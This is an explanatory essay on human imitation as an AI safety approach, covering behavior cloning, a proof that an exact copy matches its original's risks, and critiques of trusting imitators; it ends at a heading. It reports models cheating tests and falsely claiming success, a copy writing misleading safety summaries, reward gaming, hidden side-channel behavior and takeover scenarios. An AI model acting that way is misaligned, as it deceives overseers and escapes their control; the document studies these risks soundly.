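# Is a perfect imitation of a trusted person as trustworthy as that person?

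## The proposal to copy a trusted person's judgment

Human imitation is a proposed way of building safe artificial intelligence (AI). Developers choose a person whose judgment they trust, record how that person responds to many situations, and train a system to respond the same way. In one version the person is a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and the aim is to do more safety research than human researchers can manage alone. Colleagues have vetted this person and judged them competent and honest enough for the work. Supporters reason that if a system gives each response with the same probability as the person, it must be equally reliable. Researchers disagree about how far that reasoning holds when the match is only close, or when the system works faster and in stranger situations than the person ever did.

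Here, "the person" means the vetted human whose judgment developers want to imitate, and "the copy" means the system they train to produce the outputs that the person would produce. The copy's internal workings need not resemble the person's. Mind uploading, by contrast, which nobody can do yet, would reproduce the workings of a particular brain on a computer.

### Why people want a copy

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that doing this for systems much smarter than humans may take a great deal of work in very little time. AI labor can speed up the building of more capable AI, so safety work falls behind if it is left to humans, who are slow and scarce. He therefore sets an intermediate goal of building AI that can safely do all the thinking involved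 in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. A good enough copy of a top expert would meet that goal almost by definition.

The AI company Anthropic already uses language models as researchers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. In another project, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could train other models to deceive and flatter less. One reason it gave was that human researchers' time still limits progress.

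Those agents do not copy anyone in particular. Imitation is appealing as an alternative to the usual way of making an AI system good at a job, which is to score its work and train it to raise the score. For research, the score often depends on whether human reviewers approve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that training for approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the research looks better than it is. They cite developers' figures from spring 2026 showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the worry is about research in which they can't.

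Imitation trains a model to match what the person would do rather than to maximize a score. The model gains nothing in training from an argument that would impress a reviewer unless the person would have made it. Colleagues have watched the person's behavior for years and found it acceptable, whereas nobody has seen the behavior that would earn the highest possible score on a new measure. The person still makes mistakes, and Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors in human alignment research too.

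### From the copycat to simulated researchers

*Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the simplest version of the idea, a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would.

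Christiano answers some obvious objections. A person can't be in a robot's situation, but can operate the robot by remote control, so the person's outputs have the same format as the machine's. If the person is bad at the task, developers can copy a person who has help from an earlier AI. His own objection is that a machine generally can't match a human exactly, and he uses a block-stacking robot to show that the closest available imitation may be a bad one. Still, Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, treats imitation as ordinary, pointing out that object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators.

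Michael Cohen's 2019 forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes a way to build such an imitation. A group of people in a house with a computer would see images, videos and other material and respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes would count as actions, and everything between keystrokes as an observation. Developers would start with a set of candidate descriptions of how the group behaves, one of which is true, and choose the one that the recordings make most probable. They would then freeze it and run many instances at far more than human speed. Cohen hoped that enough instances could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

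A commenter replied that such a plan might come too late. They argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe has to reproduce people in detail, including quirks irrelevant to the task, while a dangerous AI needs only a rough model of them. Cohen answered that an AI trying to take over the world would also need to model human strategic reasoning and much else, and the two did not resolve the disagreement.

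Large language models made the idea seem more feasible. The alignment researcher John Wentworth used himself as an example and considered asking a model for one of his posts from the year 2050. He thought that using models to stand in for alignment researchers was the best of the simple-minded plans, since it should do no worse than the researchers themselves and might be faster. But he distinguished simulating a researcher who works undisturbed for decades from predicting the text that will appear under the researcher's name in 2050, because the prediction has to account for who, or what, will be writing by then. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a forum proposal named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is cruder. It suggests collecting everything a researcher has written, training the best available language model on it, and repeating the process when a better model comes out.

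Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most developed defense in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one. Training a system hard to be indistinguishable from humans therefore pushes it toward a safe target. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that an imitator might turn dangerous anyway, most of which involve some part of the system taking over the whole for its own ends. Their conclusion concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser failures, such as approving a bad experiment.

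### A reviewer and her copy

A fictional example with invented figures makes such everyday mistakes easier to discuss. A reviewer at an AI laboratory checks 10 experiment reports a day and decides whether each one may go ahead. On average, she wrongly clears a dangerous report once in every 1,000 reviews, or once every 100 working days, because she is tired or the danger is hard to see. She would knowingly clear a sabotaged report (one doctored to hide the harm) less than once in a million reviews. The laboratory wants a copy of her that would do 10,000 reviews a day, which would take her 1,000 working days.

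The laboratory could estimate her rate of honest mistakes from several years of her record. It could not confirm the figure for her other error rate this way, since a million reviews would take her 100,000 working days, or about 400 years. It believes that figure because of what it knows about her.

Suppose a report arrives with a log file missing. The reviewer can ask for the file, reject the report or clear it anyway. The history is everything she has seen and done so far in the task, from her instructions to the last page of the report. Given this history, she might ask for the file with probability 0.90, reject the report with probability 0.08 and clear it with probability 0.02. These three probabilities are her output distribution. If she asks and the file arrives, the history grows and her output distribution changes. Clearing the report may now be her most likely output. A policy is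 a rule that gives an output distribution for every possible history. In symbols, π(a | h) is the probability that policy π assigns to output a after history h, and for any one history these probabilities add up to 1.

The proposal uses probabilities because people do not answer the same way every time, so a copy that always gave one fixed answer would not be copying them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes digital twins of 2,058 Americans. Each twin is a language model that answers survey questions on behalf of one person, and was built from more than 500 of that person's answers. The twins predicted their originals' answers with 71.7% accuracy, which was 87.7% of the consistency that the people themselves showed when they answered twice. These figures imply that people agreed with their own earlier answers only about 82% of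 the time.

Behavior cloning is the standard way to learn a policy from a person. Developers record the situations the person faced and the actions the person took, then train a model to predict the actions from the situations. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) calls it a classical paradigm and credits Dean Pomerleau's work of 1988. The usual training rule penalizes the model whenever it gave a low probability to what the person really did. If the record holds N pairs of a history hᵢ and an action aᵢ, and q is the model's policy, the average penalty is

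L(q) = −(1/N) Σ ln q(aᵢ | hᵢ)

and training adjusts the model to make L as small as possible. Say the reviewer has met the missing log file 200 times, and compare two candidate copies:

| Next output | Her record | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the file | 180 times | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reject the report | 16 times | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Clear the report | 4 times | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average penalty | | 0.375 | 0.479 |

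Copy A gets the lower penalty because its probabilities equal her frequencies, and no other set of probabilities would do better on this record. Copy B may well be the better reviewer, since it clears incomplete reports half as often, but the formula doesn't take that into account. Even if the four clearances were mistakes, training still pushes the copy to make them 2% of the time. A system rewarded for each correct decision would instead drift toward always choosing the action that earns the most reward.

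Real histories almost never repeat 200 times, so a working copy has to guess from similar cases.

### Language models are imitators that developers then change

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained by a method much like behavior cloning. During this stage, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in huge quantities of text. The text so far serves as the history, the next word is the output, and the penalty is the one in the formula above. The result is a base model, which imitates the writing of millions of people, perhaps including our reviewer.

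Developers then train the base model further to make it a useful assistant, so no current assistant is a pure copy of anyone. This post-training commonly includes reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and so reintroduces the score that imitation was supposed to avoid.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how far the second stage moves a model away from people. They used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and computed each model's penalty on what the participants did. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but they are growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for versions trained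 to follow instructions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. Being too decisive, like Copy B, can't fully explain why post-trained models do worse. If it did, their most likely answer would match people's choices as often as before post-training, and Binz and colleagues found that it did not. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a similar shift in prose, away from the text that people naturally write.

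Copying one person is harder than resembling people in general. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin a lossy representation, because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Wang and colleagues found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while carrying little information about which individuals differ from that average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality scores. Many models' predictions stayed close to what one would guess about anybody, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception. Binz and colleagues found that telling a model a participant's age, education or questionnaire answers hardly helped.

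They did find that further training can improve a model's predictions of people. Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices in experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. But that data came from many participants. The reviewer handles 10 reports a day, which gives a model about 2,500 decisions a year to learn from.

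## The argument, premise by premise

Suppose the laboratory got past the shortage of data and had a perfect copy of its reviewer. The claim that the copy deserves the same trust as she does rests on five premises:

1. Two workers are equally trustworthy for a task if every outcome of the task is equally probable with either of them.
2. The copy is an exact match: its output distribution equals the person's after every possible history.
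3. The environment is fair: the world responds only to what was output, and not to whether the person or the copy produced it.
4. The person is reliable in the situations in which colleagues vetted them.
5. The laboratory uses the copy in those situations, and in the way it used the person.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that the copy is the person's equal. Premises 4 and 5 are needed because that equality is useful only where the person is good at the job.

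### Why an exact copy gives every event the same probability

In another example with invented figures, a report arrives without its log file, and the reviewer asks for the file (probability 0.90). The staff send it (0.70), and she reads it and clears the report (0.60). The probability that all this happens is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.378. The 0.90 and the 0.60 describe her behavior, and the 0.70 describes the laboratory's. An exact copy of her has the same 0.90 and 0.60, so if the staff treat its request as they would treat hers, the probability is also 0.378 with the copy.

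The general proof works the same way. Write a for an output and o for the world's response to it, so that a history of t steps, hₜ, is the sequence a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ. As before, π(a | h) is the probability that the worker produces output a after history h. Let μ(o | h, a) be the probability that the world then responds with o. One more step changes the probability of a history like this:

P(hₜ₊₁) = P(hₜ) × π(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ) × μ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ₊₁)

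Before the task starts, the history is empty and has probability 1 whether the person or the copy does the task. If every history of t steps has the same probability with the copy as with the person, then so does every history of t + 1 steps, because the exact match makes the π terms equal and fairness makes the μ terms equal. Repeating this step extends the result to tasks of any length.

An event such as "the laboratory runs a dangerous experiment this month" is a collection of histories, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. That sum is therefore the same with either worker, and so is the average harm, however the laboratory measures harm. The proof also covers harm that the worker doesn't see, if we count unseen events as part of the world's response and let the policies depend only on what the worker sees.

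*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) uses a similar induction to prove a more general bound for two policies in the same environment. The probabilities of their results differ by at most the sum of the differences between the policies at each step, with each difference weighted by how often the first policy reaches the situation where it occurs. If the policies match exactly, the sum is zero and their results are equally probable. Premise 2 requires a match after every history, which is more than any single task needs, since a difference in a situation that never comes up adds nothing to the sum. This stronger requirement makes the conclusion hold in every fair environment, including ones the laboratory didn't foresee.

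### What fairness requires

The fairness condition comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), who study a learner that imitates a person in a world that never restarts in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They note that imitation is easiest to define as producing outputs like the person's, although its purpose is for events to unfold as they would have with the person. Producing similar outputs doesn't guarantee this if the world treats the same action differently depending on who chose it. In that case, they write, "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes". The condition also applies to the person, because the learner hands some decisions back to them. The person must not act differently just because a machine took the earlier steps.

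Suppose the laboratory's staff send the missing file 70% of the time when the reviewer asks, but only 40% when a machine does. The course of events above then has probability 0.216 instead of 0.378, even though the copy is exact. Slow replies may do little damage, but someone who would never give a colleague a doctored report might give one to a machine. A copy that works a thousand times faster than the reviewer also changes what other people send it.

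A toy example from Cohen and colleagues incidentally shows why a copy has to match the person's probabilities and can't just repeat the person's usual choice. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to fussy clients. Each client wants a given feature, such as a Michelin star, on a certain fraction of nights. The client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as probable under some other set of fractions as under the right one. Suppose a client wants a star two nights out of three. An imitator that recommended a starred restaurant every night would make the employee's most likely choice each time, but it would lose the client within 12 recommendations, because (3/2)¹² is about 130.

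### What an exact match covers, and what a match on the record covers

If the copy matches the person exactly after every history, it is no less reliable than she is on long tasks or in new situations, two common worries about imitation. The match covers a history of 10,000 steps, and it covers one that ends with a report on a kind of experiment nobody has run before. In both cases the copy acts as she would, with the same chance of guessing or panicking. But she might do badly in such cases herself, and years of good decisions on ordinary reports may be little evidence of how she would do, so the argument needs premise 5 even for a perfect copy.

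A real laboratory could at best confirm that the copy matches her in the cases on record. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two policies produce each combination of situation and action equally often, they visit the same situations and choose each action with the same probability there. The frequency of an action in a situation is the frequency of the situation times the probability of the action, so dividing by the frequency of the situation recovers the policy. For a situation that never occurs, this would mean dividing by zero, and the two policies can differ there in any way. A laboratory with this kind of copy therefore needs premise 5 for two reasons. In an unrecorded situation, it doesn't know whether the reviewer would do well, and it doesn't know whether the copy would do what she does. A long task makes the problem worse by giving the copy more chances to reach such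 situations.

Even the recorded cases can mislead if the record leaves out something the person saw. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs two experts who choose opposite actions in the same circumstances but leave identical records, because the data omits the circumstances. Each expert's choices are the best possible for their own goal and earn nothing under the other's. Suppose our reviewer clears every report from a careful team and rejects every report from a careless one. If each team sends in half the reports and the record doesn't mention teams, a copy that cleared only the careless team's reports would produce the same record, half cleared and half rejected. The history in premise 2 therefore has to include whatever the person based the decision on, and the copy has to see it too.

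The last words of premise 5, about using the copy the way the laboratory used the person, matter even when the match is exact. The laboratory could give the copy the same report ten times, resetting it after each answer, and keep the answer it liked best. Each answer would be as likely from the copy as from the reviewer, but picking a favorite would change those probabilities, and nobody vetted her for being used that way.

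### An exact imitation and a system trained for approval

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the argument as a conditional in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He was criticizing Christiano's plan to build a very capable system from many imitations of people, each working for no more than a day. Yudkowsky wrote that if someone could build an exact imitation of a human, it would have exactly the human's alignment properties. He named Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman as people he would accept for the role, and said he would be fairly comfortable with somebody giving them "the keys to the universe" because he expected them to hand the keys back later.

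He thought this was a real advantage over training a system to win human approval. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. People can easily run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also do something else, such as vary the activity of the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. Training on what people can check leaves room for hidden behavior of this kind. An exact imitation's outputs have only the properties that the person's would have, so they include hidden behavior only as often as the person's would.

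Yudkowsky seriously doubted the "if", though. He argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a Go program that beats the historical master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A system able to learn a perfect imitation of a person would therefore be an extremely powerful AI, and developers would have to trust that AI first. An inexact imitation might need less power, but whether it could be trusted would depend on how it differed from the person. If the copy were known to be just like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points, Yudkowsky would still expect it not to slip hidden signals into its programs. If all anyone knew was that people couldn't tell it from a human, he thought the guarantee would be gone, since it could be harmful in any way that people can't detect.

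Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden extras, but he found it implausible and said his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped instead to have a smarter system oversee a weaker one while seeing some of the weaker one's reasoning, and to search for the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly. Both men accepted the conditional but expected it to be of little direct use.

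### Replacing people one at a time

The forum post *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* makes a much more ambitious argument. In the ordinary Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. The post assumes a far stronger version, in which every human has a machine counterpart whose outputs no detector can statistically distinguish from the human's. The detector may combine people and machines and use up to 10³⁰ computing operations, and the comparison might cover a year in which the person is sometimes sleepy, tipsy or surprised.

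The post then describes replacing people with their counterparts, starting with the president of the United States. If this made the world detectably different, the rest of the world would be a detector, and the counterpart would have failed the test. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until machines have replaced everyone with any influence over the world. The probabilities of all outcomes are still what they would have been under human government, and the post defines an aligned AI as one that achieves this.

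If the matches are exact and the world is fair, the conclusion follows from the induction above, with everybody else counted as part of the world at each replacement. This also settles an objection from a commenter, who worried that perfect substitutes might do something unexpected as a group, just as a sand pile can look stable as grains are added one by one and then collapse. The author replied that piles made from one well-mixed batch of sand all behave within the same range. The reply is right as long as each copy replaces its original one for one.

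However, the strong test does not require an exact match. If it could miss a difference of one in a billion in the probability of some event, the missed differences from more than eight billion replacements could add up to any difference at all. The people not yet replaced must also not find out who has been, because voters may treat a president differently if they know it is a machine, even if it says the same words. The standard is also only as good as human government. One commenter listed dictatorship, corruption and genocide among the failures that the copies would reproduce. The author replied that doing no worse than a world without AI would already be a strong success.

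Another commenter compared the strong test to a test of trustworthiness for bank tellers. An applicant passes, gets the job, steals everything within reach and flees. It would be strange to say the applicant had failed the test by stealing, because a test is meant to reveal whether applicants can be trusted before it matters. The problem is worse if the bank advertised the job on a private forum for con artists who are brilliant actors. The commenter thought training methods powerful enough to produce a superintelligence were like that forum.

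The author replied that nobody carries out the strong test, and that a machine either would or wouldn't behave like the person in all circumstances, just as a building has a center of mass whether or not anyone has measured it. This defends the definition but doesn't help a bank decide whom to hire. In the same discussion, a commenter suggested restating the post as a conditional claim that if somebody can build a machine that makes imitations of humans, the technical part of alignment is mostly solved. This is close to what Yudkowsky wrote in 2018, but it omits the word "exact".

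### Why an imitator would have to be a very bad one to take over

Cohen and Hutter's argument, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, requires much less than an exact imitation. They want to rule out only a takeover that ends in human extinction, so a copy's small errors, such as asking for log files slightly too often, don't matter. An advanced imitator only has to be good enough to avoid a mistake as basic as causing such a takeover. They conclude that anyone who predicts it would make that mistake should carefully explain every step.

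Cohen and Hutter's two claims about humans are not equally strong. The first, that no human has ever controlled all of humanity, is true, but the obvious explanation is that nobody has been able to. In the proof, lack of opportunity is part of μ, the world's responses, while π covers only a person's choices. If there are many copies and they run faster than any person, they may get opportunities that no person had, and a perfect imitation of somebody who would have seized power given the chance would seize it. The second claim, that very few humans would accept extinction, is about choices. It is stronger because accepting extinction would mean accepting the death of one's own family and friends, but it is still a prediction about people in a position that nobody has ever occupied.

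### The actress and her character

All these versions judge a copy by what it does. A common objection is that a machine playing a trustworthy person is no more that person than an actress is her character. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, by Zack M. Davis, presents this dispute as a dialogue. Its pessimist, Doomimir, likens a language model to an alien actress. He argues that being able to predict how nice people behave doesn't make you nice, just as being able to predict what people in a bar will say doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia, who is more hopeful, answers that whether the actress is really drunk doesn't matter for safety "as long as she stays in character". Doomimir gives the example of a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back, which is no reason to lend him more if he repaid it only to win your trust.

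The objection may mean that inner workings are part of trustworthiness itself, so that a copy with alien motives would be less trustworthy than the reviewer even if it acted exactly as she would in every possible case. Or it may mean that inner workings are evidence about untested cases. The con man example supports only this second claim. His motive matters because it helps predict what he will do with $5,000. If he would repay any sum, in any circumstances, with the same probability as an honest friend, a lender would have no financial reason to prefer the friend. Simplicia similarly says that a mismatch between the actress and the role must show up in behavior under some conditions. An exact match after every history rules out those conditions, including the ones in which the actress thinks nobody is watching.

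Simplicia also describes an experiment that is relevant here, although she uses it to argue that training can pin down the behavior developers want. Researchers trained small neural networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 8 makes 6. One network learned to place the numbers on a circle and work out the sum by trigonometry. Another, with a slightly different design, learned to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Unless you knew that both networks got every sum right, you would have reason to care which one you used. The midpoint method has trouble when the two numbers lie directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center. The network needed a second circle to tell such cases apart, so someone who knew how it worked would know to check those sums.

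Premise 1 concerns trustworthiness for a task, so it is compatible with valuing sincerity for its own sake, as people do in a friend. A laboratory that wants to prevent dangerous experiments would have the same chance of preventing them with either worker. But the premise assumes that the copy affects the world only through its outputs. If the copy's computer sent out cellphone signals while it was reading a report, as in Yudkowsky's example, identical decisions could have different consequences. The environment would then no longer be fair, and the proof would fail whatever the copy's motives were.

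No existing system is known to match anyone exactly, so inner workings remain important evidence about today's models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. The paper also describes a range of views about what else the model might contain. At one end, the model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a fictional monster, that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other end, it is like a neutral operating system on which the assistant runs, so the assistant's character would be a good guide to what the system does in new situations. In its own summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure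 whether the later training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text.

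## Which distribution is being copied

Premise 2 says that the copy's output distribution equals the person's. But the reviewer sees each report once, in one state of mind, and gives one answer, so nobody can observe the probabilities behind it. "Her output distribution" could mean any of three things. Take the report with the missing log file again, with new invented figures:

- Her replay probabilities are how often she would give each answer if someone could rewind the world to the moment she opened the report. On a calm day she would ask for the file in 99% of replays, and on a rushed day in 54%.
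- Her day-to-day frequencies are how often she gives each answer over many days and moods. If one day in five is rushed, she asks for the file 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90% of the time.
- An observer's forecast is the probability that somebody with limited knowledge gives to each answer. A new colleague who knows only that 70% of reviewers ask for missing files would say 70%.

The proof in the last section works for all of these, but its conclusion changes. If the copy matches an observer's forecast after every history, each event is as probable with the copy as the observer thinks it is with the person. The person's real chance of causing that event may be quite different.

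### What training on records produces

Training rewards a model for averaging over all the cases it can't tell apart. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heads with probability 50%. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. Half the flips come up heads in both cases, so the forecast looks accurate.

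A model given a long enough record of the reviewer handling similar reports could come close to matching how often she makes each decision day to day. Where the record doesn't settle what she would do, the model can only predict it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a careful imitator in a new situation must give real probability to actions the person would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.

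Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also found signs of this in Mixtral, a language model. They trained it to play a teacher, rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and limited how far it could move from the original model. It often fell silent, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which was better than a negative one. Under the tighter limit they tried, the new behavior could be at most about 22,000 times as probable as in the original model, on a suitable average. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who falls silent like this, so the original model probably already made silence more likely than it is among people.

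Johnson and colleagues propose a way to separate a person's variability from a model's ignorance, which is to collect two independent answers to each question. The model learns to predict both, and sees the first before predicting the second. With a fair coin, seeing one flip doesn't help to predict the next. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, one flip gives everything away. Write p(y) for the model's probability of answer y, and p(y | y) for its probability of y after it has seen y as the first answer. If the model predicts pairs well, the average squared gap between its probability and the true one is

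p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For the fair coin this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the unknown trick coin it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1, and the model's estimate is off by 0.5.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on blurry images that more than 50 people had labeled. Their best model estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the real figure was 0.052. A more common method trains several models and estimates their error from how much their predictions differ. With eight models, this method estimated an error of 0.014 when the real figure was 0.053. On a harder version of the task, the estimate stayed at 0.014, although the real error had risen to 0.148.

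Pairs of answers are harder to collect from one person than from a crowd. The reviewer might remember her first answer. If the laboratory waited until she had forgotten it, her mood might have changed too, so the pair would reflect her day-to-day frequencies. Her replay probabilities can't be measured, because nobody can collect two answers from the same moment.

### A reviewer who is 99% likely to be loyal

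Suppose the people who vetted the reviewer are 99% sure that she is loyal. For simplicity, suppose also that a loyal reviewer always rejects a sabotaged report and a disloyal one always clears it. Over 1,000 sabotaged reports, the real reviewer will clear either none or all of them. The 1% is the vetters' uncertainty about her loyalty, not the share of sabotaged reports she will clear.

Now suppose a copy has learned her colleagues' forecast, and the laboratory resets the copy before each report. With no memory of earlier reports, the copy clears each new one with probability 1%, so it will clear about 10 out of 1,000.

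If the copy keeps its whole history, the first report still carries a 1% risk. But suppose the copy rejects it. A disloyal reviewer would never have done so, so the probability that the person behind this history is loyal is now

(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0) = 1

and a copy that updates correctly will reject the other 999 reports as well. If it clears the first report, the same calculation makes it clear the rest. The original split of 99 to 1 survives, and the reset is what destroys it.

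| Who reviews 1,000 sabotaged reports | Average number cleared | Chance of clearing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer, as her colleagues see her | 10 | 1% |
| A copy that keeps its history | 10 | 1% |
| A copy reset before each report | 10 | over 99.99% |

The averages are equal, so the reset makes no difference to harms that add up. If one sabotaged experiment is enough for a disaster, the reset turns a 1% risk into a near certainty. But it reduces the risk of any harm that takes hundreds of disloyal decisions in a row.

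The result doesn't depend on disloyalty being all or nothing. If a disloyal reviewer cleared only one sabotaged report in ten, to avoid suspicion, the reset copy would clear each one with probability 0.1%. Its chance of clearing at least one in 1,000 would be 63%, and for the copy with a history it would still be 1%. In general, if q is the forecast and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are the decisions, then

q(a₁) × q(a₂ | a₁) × … × q(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) = q(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

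Therefore, if a copy draws each decision from the forecast given all its earlier decisions, it produces each possible career with the probability the observers gave it. Resetting the copy before each decision replaces every factor on the left with one that ignores the past. A language model that reads each report in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others, is reset in this way by default.

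More observation might not remove the last 1%, because a loyal reviewer and a patient traitor can leave identical records until a report arrives that the traitor thinks is worth the risk. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent that acts on an internal model of the world will do in a new environment. The agent's behavior alone doesn't allow a more precise prediction than these bounds.

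### Inputs that the copy lacks

The person and the copy must also be in the same situation for a comparison to make sense. In the remote-control setup from Christiano's Arbital essay, the reviewer types her decisions into the terminal the copy uses. She would still know things that the copy doesn't, such as what she heard at lunch about the team that wrote the report. Christiano thought the prediction problem would naturally account for these extra inputs, because the copy can predict her behavior from whatever it does see.

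That gives the copy a well-defined task, but it can break the promise that a copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do. Johnson and colleagues showed this with a simulated frozen lake. A traveler can take a shortcut across the ice, but one patch, in a different place each time, is unsafe. The experts always know where the patch is, while the model is given its location only half the time. When the location is hidden, an ordinary imitator picks at random among the experts' routes, because it has no information about which one is safe that day. The experts took each of these routes only when it was safe, but the imitator sometimes takes one that crosses the unsafe patch.

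Pairs of expert routes helped here too. The model divided its probability for a route by the probability it would give that route after being shown an expert taking it, and rejected the route if the ratio was far from 1. It crossed the lake as the experts did when the patch was visible to it, and otherwise kept only the routes around the lake.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Missing inputs can also cause a copy to misinterpret its own past actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and illustrate it with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

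The model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of 50%, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model acts in the expert's place, it picks a box effectively at random, say box 1. It then applies the rule it learned from the records, that whoever opens box 1 finds a prize there, and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is still 50%. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the expert knew where the prize was. The model lacks that knowledge, so its own choice provides no such evidence.

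Similarly, suppose the reviewer clears a report without its log file only when she has seen the file elsewhere. The copy's input doesn't show whether she has, so it clears a random few of the reports that lack log files. If the laboratory then asks it for a safety summary, it may write as though someone had checked those files.

The copy can fix this by treating its own action as an intervention, meaning something it did without the expert's knowledge, and learning only from the result. Ortega and colleagues compared the two approaches in a game with five slot machines. One machine paid out 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. The expert they modeled knew which machine was best and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 at random. If it counts its own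 pick as evidence, that machine's chance rises to 60% before it sees the result. If the machine then pays nothing, the chance falls only to 33%, still above the initial 20%. An imitator that ignored its own pick would correctly lower the chance to 8%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it learned from its own picks, but found the best machine in all three when it ignored those picks.

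More recordings of the expert don't solve the problem, because they show only what followed the expert's own actions. Even if another recording shows the expert taking the same action as the model, the hidden facts may have been different in that case. To learn what to do after its own mistakes, the model needs an expert who knows the hidden facts to say what they would do next. The problem is small, however, if the model's observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

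Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a different remedy in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. They retrained the model on its own attempts at opening a padlock with 15 switches. The expert players it first learned from knew the whole code, but the last five settings changed from game to game, so the model couldn't learn them. It learned instead that a lock always opens after a player has set those switches. Retraining on its own games, with the failures marked as failures, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%, because it still didn't know the code.

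Douglas and colleagues also describe a case where a model acts as if someone else will make its later moves. In one game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later choices. Among winners who play at random, two-thirds started with a heart, because few of those who started with a diamond went on to choose two more. A model trained on random players and told to play like a winner therefore usually starts with a heart, as if a random player were going to finish the game. If it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and win every time. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on winning games fixes this, but the model then moves toward the best possible play and away from the players it was copying.

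### Which of its own actions a copy should learn from

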